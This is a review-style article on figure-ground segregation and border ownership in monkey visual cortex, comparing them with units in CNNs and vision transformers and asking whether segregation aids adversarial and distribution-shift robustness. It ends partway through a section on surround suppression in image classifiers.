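# Figure-ground segregation in vision models and primate cortex, and its bearing on robustness

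## What figure-ground segregation is, and why it might make vision robust

Figure-ground segregation is the separation of an image into the regions that belong to an object (the figure) and the regions that lie behind it (the ground). Gestalt psychologists, who studied how perception organises parts into wholes, described it early in the twentieth century. Its best-known demonstration is Rubin's vase, a drawing in which viewers see either a vase or two faces in profile, depending on which side of the outline they take to be the object. Since the 1990s neuroscientists have recorded signs of figure-ground segregation in the visual cortex of monkeys, and more recently computer scientists have looked for something similar in artificial networks that classify images. These networks still make mistakes that people rarely make, for instance when a familiar object appears against an unfamiliar background.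 One proposed remedy is to make them better at separating objects from their backgrounds.

### An edge with two possible owners

In *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex*, Franken and Reynolds illustrate the problem with two images. In the first, a light grey square lies on a dark grey background, and a small circle marks a spot on the square's upper right edge. In the second, a dark grey square lies on a light grey background, on the opposite side of the same spot. Inside the circle the two images are identical, with light grey to the lower left, dark grey to the upper right, and a straight edge between them. Yet people see the edge as the border of the light square in the first image and of the dark square in the second. No measurement inside the circle can determine whether the edge belongs to a light or a dark square, because the evidence for that, the square's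 other three edges and its four corners, lies outside the circle.

The same difficulty arises for a neuron early in the visual system, because it responds to only a small part of the scene. Its receptive field is the part of the image in which a stimulus by itself can make it fire. A stimulus outside the receptive field evokes no firing on its own, but it can change the neuron's response to an unchanged stimulus inside (Zhu, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*). This effect is called contextual modulation.

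Several effects fit this description. In surround suppression, stimuli around the receptive field reduce the response, usually most strongly when they resemble the stimulus inside it. In figure-ground modulation, the same patch of texture evokes a stronger response when it is part of a figure than when it is part of the ground. A neuron with border ownership selectivity responds differently to an edge depending on which side the object is on, as in the two grey squares.

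According to the review *Visual cortical processing* (2023), the neurons in the classic border ownership experiments had receptive fields about half a degree of visual angle across, while the squares measured four degrees or more on a side. In *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*, von der Heydt (2015) recalls his surprise at first finding such a cell, which seemed to detect a figure larger than its receptive field. Information about the rest of the figure had to reach the cell from elsewhere in the brain.

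### The route from V1 to IT

Signals from the eye enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex, V1, and the pathway for recognising objects continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, IT. Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, outline how neurons' responses change along this pathway. V1 neurons respond to bars and edges at particular angles. Some V4 neurons prefer a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's boundary, and IT neurons combine such pieces into larger shapes, including faces. Receptive fields grow at each step. V2 depends so heavily on V1 that it falls silent when experimenters silence V1, as *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* points out.

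Feedforward connections carry signals from earlier visual areas to later ones. Lateral connections link neurons within an area, and feedback connections run from later areas back to earlier ones. Feedforward input largely determines how a V1 neuron responds to a stimulus inside its receptive field. Most accounts attribute contextual modulation to lateral connections, feedback or both, since these can carry information from distant parts of the image.

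The visual cortex is only approximately a hierarchy with V1 at the bottom and IT at the top. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) describe several complications in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* Some feedforward connections skip levels, and about two-thirds of all possible pairs of visual areas are directly connected, usually in both directions. Response times in areas at different levels overlap. A neuron may also carry more abstract information later in its response than at the start. Engineers have nonetheless long used a similar hierarchy in convolutional neural networks.

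### How far a model unit's window reaches

A convolutional neural network (CNN) receives an image as a grid of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. Its first model layer slides small filters across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by learned weights and adds them up, and the layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The next layer does the same to the results. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains that, as a result, each unit depends on a local window of pixels, which is wider in later layers.

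In a purely feedforward CNN with filters three pixels wide, moved one pixel at a time, a unit in model layer *n* depends on a window 2*n* + 1 pixels wide, which is three pixels in the first layer and seven in the third. Real networks widen the window faster by shrinking the grid between layers, but a unit at any depth still depends only on the pixels in its window. Suppose one edge of a 60-pixel-wide square crosses a seven-pixel window far from any corner. If the pixels in the window are the same whichever side the square lies on, the unit gives the same output in both cases, and training cannot change this.

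Engineers usually call this whole window the receptive field, a broader use of the term than neuroscientists'. The part of the window where a stimulus can drive the unit by itself may be smaller. If it is, the rest of the window can act as context, so a deeper CNN unit could in principle show contextual modulation without lateral or feedback connections.

A vision transformer (ViT) has no such gradual widening built in. It cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, as *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022) explains, and processes them much as a language model processes words. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. In each layer, self-attention lets every patch draw on every other, with weights that depend on the patches' contents. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

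A patch can therefore draw on the far corner of the image in the first model layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured the average distance over which each head in trained ViTs gathers information. The lowest model layers had both local and far-reaching heads, while every head in the highest layers reached far. When the researchers trained large ViTs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without also using a much larger dataset, the lower model layers did not learn to work locally and the models performed much worse. So a ViT has early access to the evidence that would settle which side owns an edge, but it may not use it for that purpose.

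### Two ways to throw a model off

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The usual rule is that the attacker can change each colour value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. If *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one, then |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows every value to move by one step. People cannot normally see such a change. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which examines whether more human-like models are more secure, tests budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Saving the image in the ordinary format would round away a quarter-step change, so such changes exist only in the numbers that enter the network.

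Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images of this kind. The standard way to raise it is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that an attack alters during training. This helps, but the gains are limited and the method has drawbacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four strong, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 4/255. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 79.7% on clean images to 62.3% under a standard battery of attacks, and the weakest's fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. Models without such training do far worse. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that the original LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, fails almost completely at 8/255.

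Distribution shift occurs without an attacker, when test images differ from the training images in background, texture, style or quality. Distribution-shift robustness is accuracy on those test images. A classifier trained mostly on images of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand instead of cows from camels. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured this kind of failure on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of water or land. They trained an ordinary classifier only on matching pairs, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and then tested it on all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination was 33.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two kinds of bird, so the background evidently biased the classifier towards the wrong answer. Even when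 the training set included a few hundred mismatched images, accuracy on the worst combination reached only 74.9%.

Image quality also matters. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports limited robustness in industry-scale vision models, the large general-purpose networks that developers use to build other applications.

### Why isolating the object might help, and why it might not

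If a system isolates a cow before classifying it, the grass and scattered texture elsewhere in the picture can no longer mislead it, so it should make fewer errors. Figure-ground segregation might also help with objects the system has never seen. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an unknown obstacle on the road, which a driver has to separate from its surroundings in order to react, but need not recognise.

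*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on images with changed backgrounds. The researchers used a separate segmentation model to cut each image into objects, picked the one that seemed to be the subject, and passed only that object to a classifier. Accuracy rose on all their benchmarks and sometimes reached 100%. Picking the right object was the difficult step. In one version, the researchers used the correct label to choose the object, which no deployed system could do, to measure how much good masks would help if the choice were perfect.

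Similar evidence exists for adversarial attacks. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) took small images of digits and clothes, whose outlines are easy to obtain, and removed whatever the attacker had changed in the background. This made the models much more robust. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found that training on segmented objects also raised adversarial robustness. Both papers describe their results as an upper bound, because the attacker could not alter the mask, which came from outside the model, and had fewer pixels to work with once the background was removed.

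A vision system has to compute its own mask, and an attacker can target that computation too. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* for networks that assign every pixel to a class. An imperceptible change to the image could make such a network mislabel almost all the pixels of a chosen class, such as pedestrians in a street scene, while leaving its other labels nearly unchanged. This supports a rival view that separating figure from ground and resisting adversarial changes are different abilities, and that a system may have either without the other.

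Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial robustness and robustness to natural distribution shifts can conflict. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a linear model, which predicts by adding up features multiplied by weights. If an attacker can change the features by a total of at most ε, measured as a straight-line (ℓ₂) distance, the prediction can shift by at most ε times the length of the weight vector. A weight of 1 on a single feature of the object gives a length of 1. Splitting that weight equally among four features that carry the same signal reduces the length to one half, which halves the largest shift the attacker can cause. If three of those four features belong to the background, adversarial training therefore encourages the model to rely on the background.

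Under the per-pixel budget described earlier, what matters is the sum of the weights' sizes. That sum stays at 1 however the weights are spread, so the incentive disappears unless the background features vary on a larger scale than the object's. The experiments broadly agree with this. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that they relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did, especially when trained with the straight-line limit. This is good evidence that adversarial robustness can arise without figure-ground segregation, and that training for it can even weaken segregation. It remains unclear what would happen in a network designed to segregate figures.

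Robustness does not guarantee human-like judgement either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but their average had to be 50% because exactly one classifier in each disagreeing pair matches the person's choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

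### Three questions to keep apart

Researchers usually test whether a model contains figure-ground information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen model's activations. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* reports that such probes could tell figure from ground in all 25 vision transformers it examined, and did much worse on untrained versions of the same networks. But a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses to produce its answer.

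A narrower question is whether a model represents figure-ground information in the same form as cortex does. This can be tested on single units, as neuroscientists do with neurons. The content of the receptive field stays fixed while the object moves from one side to the other, or figure and ground are swapped, and the test is whether the unit's response changes as a neuron's would. A model might pass the probe test and fail this one, for example if it represents objects only in its late layers or in a pattern spread over many units.

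Testing whether any of this makes the model robust, and against what, requires measuring accuracy under attack and on shifted images separately. Preferably, the test would also alter figure-ground processing while leaving the rest of the model alone. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes close to such an intervention. It traces how BEiT, a vision transformer, assigns figure and ground to particular attention heads, and proposes that steering those heads has implications for robustness and safety. But controlling how a model divides up an ambiguous shape does not establish that the model will be more accurate on attacked photographs.

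## What recordings from monkey cortex show

Neurophysiologists measure contextual modulation by lowering electrodes into a monkey's visual cortex and counting the spikes that neurons fire while a picture is on the screen. They first map a neuron's receptive field with small bars or patches, then change the picture only outside it.

### Suppression by similar surroundings

When a V1 neuron responds to a small patch of stripes, surround suppression is usually strongest if the stripes around the patch have the same orientation. In *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, Obeid and Miller (2025) simulated a piece of V1 to explain this and related effects.

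The usual mathematical description is divisive normalization. It takes a neuron's drive, the excitation that the stimulus in the receptive field supplies, and divides it by the pooled activity of the neuron's neighbours plus a constant:

*R* = *kD* / (σ + Σ *wⱼDⱼ*)

*R* is the firing rate, *D* the neuron's own drive and *k* a scaling factor. Each neighbour *j* contributes its drive *Dⱼ* multiplied by a weight *wⱼ*, and the constant σ keeps the result finite when the neighbours are silent.

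With invented values of *k* = 50 spikes per second, *D* = 20 and σ = 10, and a pool of 10 from the small patch alone, the neuron fires at 50 × 20 / (10 + 10) = 50 spikes per second. A surround with the same orientation excites neighbours with similar preferences, which have large weights. If their total drive is 60 and their weight is 0.5, the pool grows by 30 and the rate falls by 60%, to 1,000 / 50 = 20 spikes per second. A surround at right angles excites other neighbours just as strongly, but if their weight is only 0.1, the pool grows by 6 and the rate falls by 23%, to 1,000 / 26, or about 38 spikes per second.

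With fixed weights, the formula wrongly predicts that the most suppressive surround always matches the neuron's own preferred orientation. In V1, the most suppressive surround matches whatever orientation is in the centre, even if the neuron prefers another. Obeid and Miller reproduced this qualitatively in a model with 5,625 excitatory and 5,625 inhibitory cells, but only when nearby cells had strong connections across a wide range of preferred orientations. They assumed that lateral connections within V1 carry the surround's influence, but noted that a loop through higher areas could contribute.

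Surround suppression makes some figures stand out. Texture near a border has fewer similar neighbours than texture in the middle of a uniform field, so neurons responding to it are suppressed less. But this happens on both sides of the border, whichever side is the figure. Well inside a large figure, the surround is as uniform as it is well inside the ground, so a stronger response at the figure's centre needs a further explanation.

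### Stronger responses on the figure

In 1995, Victor Lamme reported that V1 neurons in monkeys fire more when their receptive field lies on a figure than when it lies on the background, even if it contains identical line segments. Short segments of one orientation filled the screen, except in a square region where the segments had another orientation. By moving the square and swapping the two orientations, he could put the same segments in a neuron's receptive field as part of either the square or the background.

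Rossi, Desimone and Ungerleider questioned in 2001 whether the enhancement in V1 was figure-ground modulation. They found it only when the figure was about as small as the receptive field, roughly one degree across, and attributed it to the nearby border, an effect that surround suppression could explain. The evidence from V4 is more consistent. Neurons there respond more strongly to a textured figure even when the monkey is attending elsewhere, and monkeys with damage to V4 have difficulty distinguishing shapes made of oriented lines.

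A neuron can respond more strongly to a figure than to the ground because the figure raises the response, because the ground lowers it, or both. To separate these effects, Poort, Self and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Segregation Causes Early Figure Enhancement and Later Ground Suppression*, compared both responses with the response to a uniform texture that contained no figure. If a neuron fires 36 spikes per second on the figure, 24 on the ground and 30 on the uniform texture, the difference of 12 spikes per second between figure and ground consists of 6 of enhancement and 6 of suppression. Dividing that difference by the sum of the figure and ground rates gives a modulation index of 12 / 60 = 0.2, which by itself does not distinguish enhancement from suppression.

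In monkeys performing a texture segregation task, Poort and colleagues found enhanced responses to the figure and suppressed responses to the ground in both V1 and V4. The enhancement came early and the suppression later. Neurons with strong enhancement were no more likely than others to show strong suppression, which suggests that at least partly separate processes produce the two effects.

Even the enhancement is slow for V1. Zhu and colleagues cite a delay of about 55 milliseconds (ms) between the start of the neuron's response and the enhancement at the centre of a figure. They also cite earlier findings that anaesthesia suppresses the enhancement and that it disappears when the animal fails to perceive the figure. Researchers still disagree about how much it depends on attention.

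### Which side owns the edge

Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt (2000), in *Coding of border ownership in monkey visual cortex*, put the edge of a figure on the receptive field and asked whether the response depended on the side where the figure lay. The standard test has four displays. The object lies to the left or right of the edge, and in each position the edge runs either from light to dark or from dark to light. An invented neuron might respond as follows, in spikes per second:

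| Edge in the receptive field | Object on the left | Object on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Light to dark | 36 | 14 |
| Dark to light | 24 | 6 |

Within each row the edge is identical and only the object's side differs. The neuron averages 30 spikes per second for objects on the left and 10 for objects on the right. *Border ownership selectivity differs with cell class in visual area V4* (Azadi, Didehvar and Franken, 2025) defines the border ownership index as the difference between the two rates divided by their sum, which here is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. An index of 0 means the neuron has no side preference, and 1 means it fires for one side only. This neuron also prefers light-to-dark edges, but averaging over the rows keeps that preference out of the index. Zhu and colleagues divide by the neuron's maximum response instead, which gives a larger value for the same neuron. Index values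 from different laboratories are therefore not directly comparable.

Zhou and colleagues found the selectivity in about half of the V2 neurons that responded to edges. It was also prominent in V4 but less common in V1. Later studies found broadly similar proportions. In V1, Zhu and colleagues found it in 133 of 621 neurons (21.4%), even though their monkeys were under anaesthesia. Franken and Reynolds found it in 51.1% of 685 V4 neurons, and Azadi and colleagues in about a third. Azadi and colleagues also found that the selectivity was stronger in neurons whose spike shape marked them as probable pyramidal cells, which send signals on to other areas, than in probable inhibitory cells.

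In V1, the preference usually depends on the edge's contrast. Only 6.0% of the neurons Zhu and colleagues recorded signalled the object's side regardless of contrast, while another 15.5% did so depending on contrast. When Zhou and colleagues changed the cues that defined the figure, some neurons kept signalling the same side, others stopped signalling for some displays, and few reversed. In later recordings from V2 and V3 with a wider set of artificial figures, reversals were common for some displays and no single neuron passed every test, although the average over many neurons was reliable.

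*Figure and Ground in the Visual Cortex* describes how V2 combines stereoscopic cues, the small differences between the two eyes' images, with Gestalt rules about which regions look like figures. Neurons that prefer a flat square on the left generally also prefer the left side when stereoscopic depth places that side nearer. Von der Heydt concludes that the cortex treats a plain square as an object in front of a background, although it could equally be a window.

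One experiment shows how far the context reaches. The experimenters broke the outline of a square into eight fragments, four edges and four corners, and kept one edge fragment in a neuron's receptive field. Most fragments on the neuron's preferred side raised its response, and fragments on the other side lowered it. When the receptive field was empty, the same fragments produced no response, so the context only adjusts a response that the edge has already evoked.

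Another experiment changed which object an edge appears to belong to without changing the edge itself. Four squares with sharp corners, suitably arranged, look like two crossing transparent bars. With rounded corners, they look like four separate squares, and the inner edges appear to belong to the opposite side. The average signal in V2 switched sides in the same way, so the neurons do more than measure which side has more contours.

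Franken and Reynolds found that V4 neurons that lie above one another in the cortex tend to prefer the same side. Where one probe found at least four selective neurons, an average of 74.4% of them shared a preference. Across the whole sample, the two opposite preferences were about equally common. The preference was also less tied to edges than earlier work had assumed. It appeared in 36.8% of the neurons with no preferred edge orientation. Of the selective neurons tested for the range of directions they preferred, 18.0% preferred objects across a continuous range at least 120 degrees wide. Such a neuron signals roughly where an object lies relative to its receptive field, for edges of several orientations.

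For simple squares, the border-ownership signal appears about 70 ms after the picture does, or 10 to 35 ms after the neuron begins to respond. This is earlier than the enhancement at the centre of a textured figure. Border ownership also survives anaesthesia, as Zhu and colleagues found, but the texture enhancement does not. The two may therefore depend on different circuits, so a model that reproduces one may not reproduce the other.

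### Photographs and fragments of photographs

Tests with squares on plain backgrounds don't show whether these neurons can process ordinary scenes. In *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*, Williford and von der Heydt (2016) tested V2 neurons with photographs of animals, people and other objects. They placed an object's contour on the receptive field, then rotated the whole photograph by 180 degrees around that point to move the object to the other side. They changed the colours to restore the direction of contrast.

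The control is weaker than with squares, because the rotation also reverses the direction in which a contour bulges. The researchers therefore also showed the small patch around the receptive field by itself, to measure the effect of the local content. Of 140 neurons, 63% signalled the owner of a square's edge and 46% did so for the full photographs. These shares may be somewhat high, since the researchers sometimes skipped neurons that had done poorly with squares. In 38 neurons, the researchers could trace the effect to the context beyond the patch.

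Across the population the signal for photographs was 44% as strong as the signal for squares, but it arrived just as early, within 70 ms. The patches alone produced only a brief signal that soon faded. Few neurons were right every time. After a correction for random variation in firing, 13 of the 65 neurons with a significant effect gave the same answer for more than 80% of scenes, and three did so for more than 90%. (V1 neurons, too, respond more strongly to the borders that people mark as important in photographs, according to Papale et al. (2024), in *V1 neurons are tuned to perceptual borders in natural scenes*.)

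In *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches*, Yamane, Kodama and colleagues (2020) recorded from V4 using images designed to exclude most of the context. They cut 105 small pieces out of photographs, each with a contour through the middle, and added mirror images. They also made silhouettes of the pieces, black on one side of the contour and white on the other. They tested whether a neuron fired differently when the centre of its receptive field lay on the figure side of the contour rather than the ground side. About a quarter of the neurons that responded to the pieces showed this difference.

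Judgments based on a single neuron's firing were correct for only 55–62% of the pieces, compared with 50% for guessing. Yamane and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the firing of many neurons together. With a few tens of neurons, it classified up to 85% of the pieces correctly.

The low result for single neurons may have several causes besides poor coding in V4. The monkeys were under anaesthesia, and the researchers kept every responsive neuron instead of selecting promising ones. People also disagreed about the pieces, with an average consistency of 69%, so the correct answer was sometimes doubtful. Unlike the square test, the experiment does not isolate contextual modulation, because the shapes and textures inside the receptive field changed from piece to piece. It does show that V4 contains usable figure-ground information even when most of the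 scene is missing, but the classifier, like a linear probe on a model, cannot establish that later stages use it.

Kimura, Kodama and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same recordings in *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* to find where the figure has to lie for a neuron to fire most. They turned each image into a map with +1 for figure and −1 for ground, weighted each map by the number of spikes the image evoked, and averaged the maps. They then subtracted the unweighted average of all the maps, so that a location would not get a high value just because it was usually figure.

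For example, if a location is figure in an image that evokes nine spikes and ground in one that evokes three, its spike-weighted average is (9 − 3) / 12 = 0.5. The unweighted average is 0, so the neuron appears to favour figure there.

About half of the neurons had a clear field of this kind. Typically, a region near the centre of the receptive field favoured figure or ground, and the area around it favoured the opposite. The regions that favoured figure were smaller than those that favoured ground, in line with the Gestalt rule that people tend to see smaller regions as figures. The share of neurons is higher than the quarter that Yamane and colleagues found, partly because the method considers the whole layout of figure and ground instead of only the centre of the receptive field. The method's main weakness is that neighbouring locations in photographs usually belong to the same region,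 which blurs the fields. Kimura and colleagues compared the neurons' fields with those of an ideal simulated neuron for the same images, and many looked similar.

### The thin evidence from IT

Far less is known about figure and ground in IT, where neurons respond to whole shapes and objects. In the most direct result, Baylis and Driver (2001) reported that IT neurons kept their preferences among shapes when the contrast reversed or the shape was mirrored, but not when figure and ground changed places along the same contour. A neuron that registered only the contour would have kept its preference then too. IT neurons therefore seem to respond to the shape of the figure, which requires the brain to have already determined which side is the figure. But the stimuli were simple artificial shapes, and the result does not establish where in the brain figure and ground are assigned.

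Some indirect evidence about objects in cluttered photographs comes from people. *Foreground-Background Segmentation Revealed during Natural Image Viewing* used brain imaging to study the lateral occipital complex, a human region that responds to objects. Activity there reflected the object's shape and texture and was unaffected by the background. The region might suppress the background, or its neurons might respond to features that objects have and backgrounds lack, such as a cat's whiskers. Brain imaging averages over many neurons, so it cannot repeat the test that compares one neuron's responses to the same content as figure and as ground. V1, V2 and V4 provide much firmer targets for comparing a model with cortex.

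### Feedback or a single pass?

The cortex has six layers. Feedforward signals arrive mainly in layer 4, in the middle, while lateral and feedback connections mostly end in the superficial layers above it and the deep layers below. The layer where a signal first appears is therefore a clue to its source.

Franken and Reynolds used probes with 32 contacts to record from all depths of V4 at once. A small ring in the receptive field evoked spikes first in layer 4, at 47.8 ms, and slightly later in the deep and superficial layers. Border ownership signals appeared first in the deep layers, where they reached their threshold at 75.8 ms, compared with 94.7 ms in layer 4 and 97.7 ms in the superficial layers. Two other definitions of onset time gave 58.8 and 89.9 ms for the same deep neurons, but the deep layers came first under all three.

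Border ownership signals appeared in the deep layers of V4 before they appeared in layer 4. If V4 simply inherited these signals from V2, its main source of feedforward input, they should appear in layer 4 at least as early as elsewhere. Deep neurons are not faster in general, since their sensitivity to the direction of contrast developed no earlier than in the other layers. They might still compute border ownership by combining many feedforward signals from layer 4. Franken and Reynolds think this unlikely, partly because layer 4 projects most densely to the superficial layers, where the signal came last. This inference from anatomy is reasonable, but they did not test it directly.

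Poort and colleagues found a similar pattern for textured figures in V1. Figure enhancement and ground suppression were both strongest in the superficial and deep layers and weaker in layer 4. Electrical signs of synaptic input also pointed to the layers that receive feedback. However, *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex* notes, about a similar experiment in monkeys, that some feedforward input from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex, goes directly to layer 6. An effect in deep V1 could therefore be partly feedforward. In that paper's human imaging data, the signal from higher areas was strongest towards the superficial layers and not in the deep ones, though imaging and spike recordings measure different things.

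Zhu and colleagues examined the order in which V1 neurons fired. When one neuron tends to fire a few milliseconds before another, signals may be flowing from the first to the second. Neurons in the superficial and deep layers were more likely to fire ahead of those in the middle layers during the border ownership test than when a small striped patch filled the receptive field. Pairs in which this lead was stronger also had stronger border ownership signals. The relation is modest, since the statistical model that included it explained only 11% of the variation. It is also a correlation, and it cannot separate feedback from lateral connections, because both arrive in largely the same layers.

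Travel time helps to distinguish lateral connections from feedback as the source of border ownership signals. Lateral fibres conduct at 0.1 to 0.4 mm/ms. At 0.2 mm/ms, a signal takes 100 ms to cross 20 mm of cortex. V1 and V2 are large, and the far edges of a figure may well be represented that far from the recorded neuron, yet border ownership appears within 10 to 35 ms of the first response. Fibres to and from higher areas run through the white matter beneath the cortex and conduct about ten times faster. A loop through a nearby area, where neurons have larger receptive fields, could therefore deliver the information in time.

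The feedback cannot come from object recognition in IT. Williford and von der Heydt point out that neurons there begin to respond at about 80 ms and become selective for shape only at about 130 ms, well after border ownership has appeared in V2. *Visual cortical processing* draws the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues had already argued from the short latencies that the signal arises within the visual cortex rather than descending from higher levels. Any feedback must therefore start in intermediate areas such as V3, V4 or the motion area MT, and must act before the object is recognized.

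von der Heydt describes a circuit that would do this. It contains hypothetical grouping cells in a higher area, each of which adds up signals from edges arranged roughly in a ring. A border ownership neuron has connections only with grouping cells on one side of its receptive field. When a figure lies on that side, its edges activate those grouping cells, which send feedback that strengthens the neuron's response. A neuron with the same receptive field and the opposite preference is connected to grouping cells on the other side, and the two neurons inhibit each other.

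If this circuit exists, two neurons that receive feedback from the same grouping cell should tend to fire at the same moment. Martin and von der Heydt recorded pairs of border ownership neurons and found this synchrony when both neurons responded to the same object and their preferred sides pointed towards it. They did not find it when the neurons responded to different objects, or when their preferences did not fit a common object. This supports the idea of a shared source of feedback, although they did not record from any grouping cells.

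The circuit also explains how attention affects border ownership neurons. Border ownership signals appear even for objects that the monkey ignores, and attention strengthens them only slightly. But attention to an object raises a neuron's response mainly when the object is on the neuron's preferred side. The circuit produces this asymmetry without any further assumption if attention acts on the grouping cells.

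Feedforward accounts remain possible in principle. *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* describes a simulated network in which figure and ground separate in a single forward pass, without feedback. Adding inhibitory feedback lowered the first model layer's response to the figure by 40% but increased the difference between figure and ground in the second layer. *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation* describes a model of the visual areas with feedback built in. Its V1 units responded first to the texture, most strongly at the edge of the figure, and attention took effect later, much as in monkeys. Both kinds of model can produce plausible responses, so choosing between them requires evidence from the recordings.

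The recordings favour the view that feedback from intermediate areas produces border ownership selectivity in V2 and V4, mostly because of the short delays and the early signal in the deep layers. This evidence is circumstantial, since none of these experiments included switching off the feedback to test whether the selectivity disappeared. The argument also relies on facts about cortex that need not hold for an artificial network. A feedforward network has no slow fibres for feedback to bypass, and a deep unit with a wide receptive field could respond to an edge exactly as a V2 neuron does while getting its information by another route.

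### Signatures to look for in a model

The signal also lasts longer than its cause. O'Herron and von der Heydt showed a square with one edge in the receptive field and then changed the display so that only an ambiguous edge remained. For about a second, the neurons kept signalling the side where the square had been. Together with the other recordings, this gives five properties to look for in a model unit:

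- Response gain: context raises or lowers the response to what is in the receptive field, but evokes no response when the field is empty.
- Side preference: the unit responds more to an identical edge when the object is on one particular side, and in many V2 and V4 neurons this holds for both directions of contrast.
- Delay: the preference appears after the response has begun, by 10 to 35 ms for border ownership and by about 55 ms for the centre of a textured figure.
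- Tolerance: the preferred side stays the same for small and large objects (V2 tests used squares of 3 and 8 degrees) and, in some V4 neurons, over a wide range of object positions.
- Persistence: the preference outlasts the evidence for it by about a second.

An ordinary image classifier processes a picture in one forward pass, so it can show the first two properties and tolerance. Delay and persistence require a network whose activity changes over time.

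## Testing model units the way neurons are tested

Researchers can repeat most of these recordings on an artificial network by measuring a unit's activation instead of counting a neuron's spikes. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair call this approach artiphysiology in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They showed AlexNet, a CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs, 362 simple shapes that earlier researchers had shown to V4 neurons. Many of AlexNet's units responded most strongly to a certain curvature at a certain place on a shape's boundary, as many V4 neurons do.

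Units in a network are in some ways easier to test than neurons in a monkey. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so most of AlexNet's 1.5 million units are copies of one another at different positions, and Pospisil and colleagues needed to test only 22,096. A unit also gives the same output every time it receives the same picture. Researchers can also repeat the test on an untrained copy with random weights to see whether a property comes from training or from the architecture. In the untrained AlexNet, only 14% of units fitted the curvature description with a correlation above 0.5, and none fitted as well as the best trained units.

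Researchers test CNN units for contextual modulation the same way they test neurons. The hard part is mapping the receptive field, which has no sharp edge inside a unit's window. If researchers draw the field too small, stimuli meant for the surround drive the unit directly, and the researchers may mistake that response for contextual modulation.

### Surround suppression in image classifiers

Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, tested two purely feedforward ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers. For each unit, they found the stripe width and orientation that drove it most strongly, then enlarged the striped patch until the response stopped growing. They defined the centre as the smallest patch that evoked at least 95% of the peak response. The surround began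 slightly further out and extended to the edge of the unit's window. In VGG16, this window is 14 pixels wide in model layer 4 and 92 pixels wide in model layer 10.

They excluded units whose response hardly varied and units whose centre filled less than 30% or more than 70% of the window. About half the units remained in most model layers, but none remained in VGG16 before layer 4.

In most layers of AlexNet and VGG16, the surround suppressed the average unit's response most when it had the same orientation as the centre, and least when the orientations differed. Untrained networks showed no such relation, so it came from learning to classify photographs. The amount of suppression was closest to that in V1 in AlexNet's third layer and VGG16's tenth. The networks thus reproduce the form of the effect, but the tenth of thirteen layers is an odd place for the closest match, since V1 is the first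 cortical stage.

When the stripes in the centre turn away from a V1 neuron's preferred orientation, the orientation of the most suppressive surround also turns to follow them. Pan and colleagues found the same behaviour, on average, from layer 6 of VGG16 onwards, and less clearly in AlexNet. They explain it with a small two-layer model.

Suppose the first layer has one unit for horizontal stripes and one for vertical stripes. Each gives 1 when its pattern is in the centre, subtracts 0.8 when its pattern is in the surround, and ignores the other pattern. The network then sets negative outputs to zero, as AlexNet and VGG16 do. A unit in the second layer adds the horizontal unit's output to half the vertical unit's output (the half is an invented weight). Its response is:

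| Centre | Horizontal surround | Vertical surround |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Vertical | 0.5 | 0.1 |

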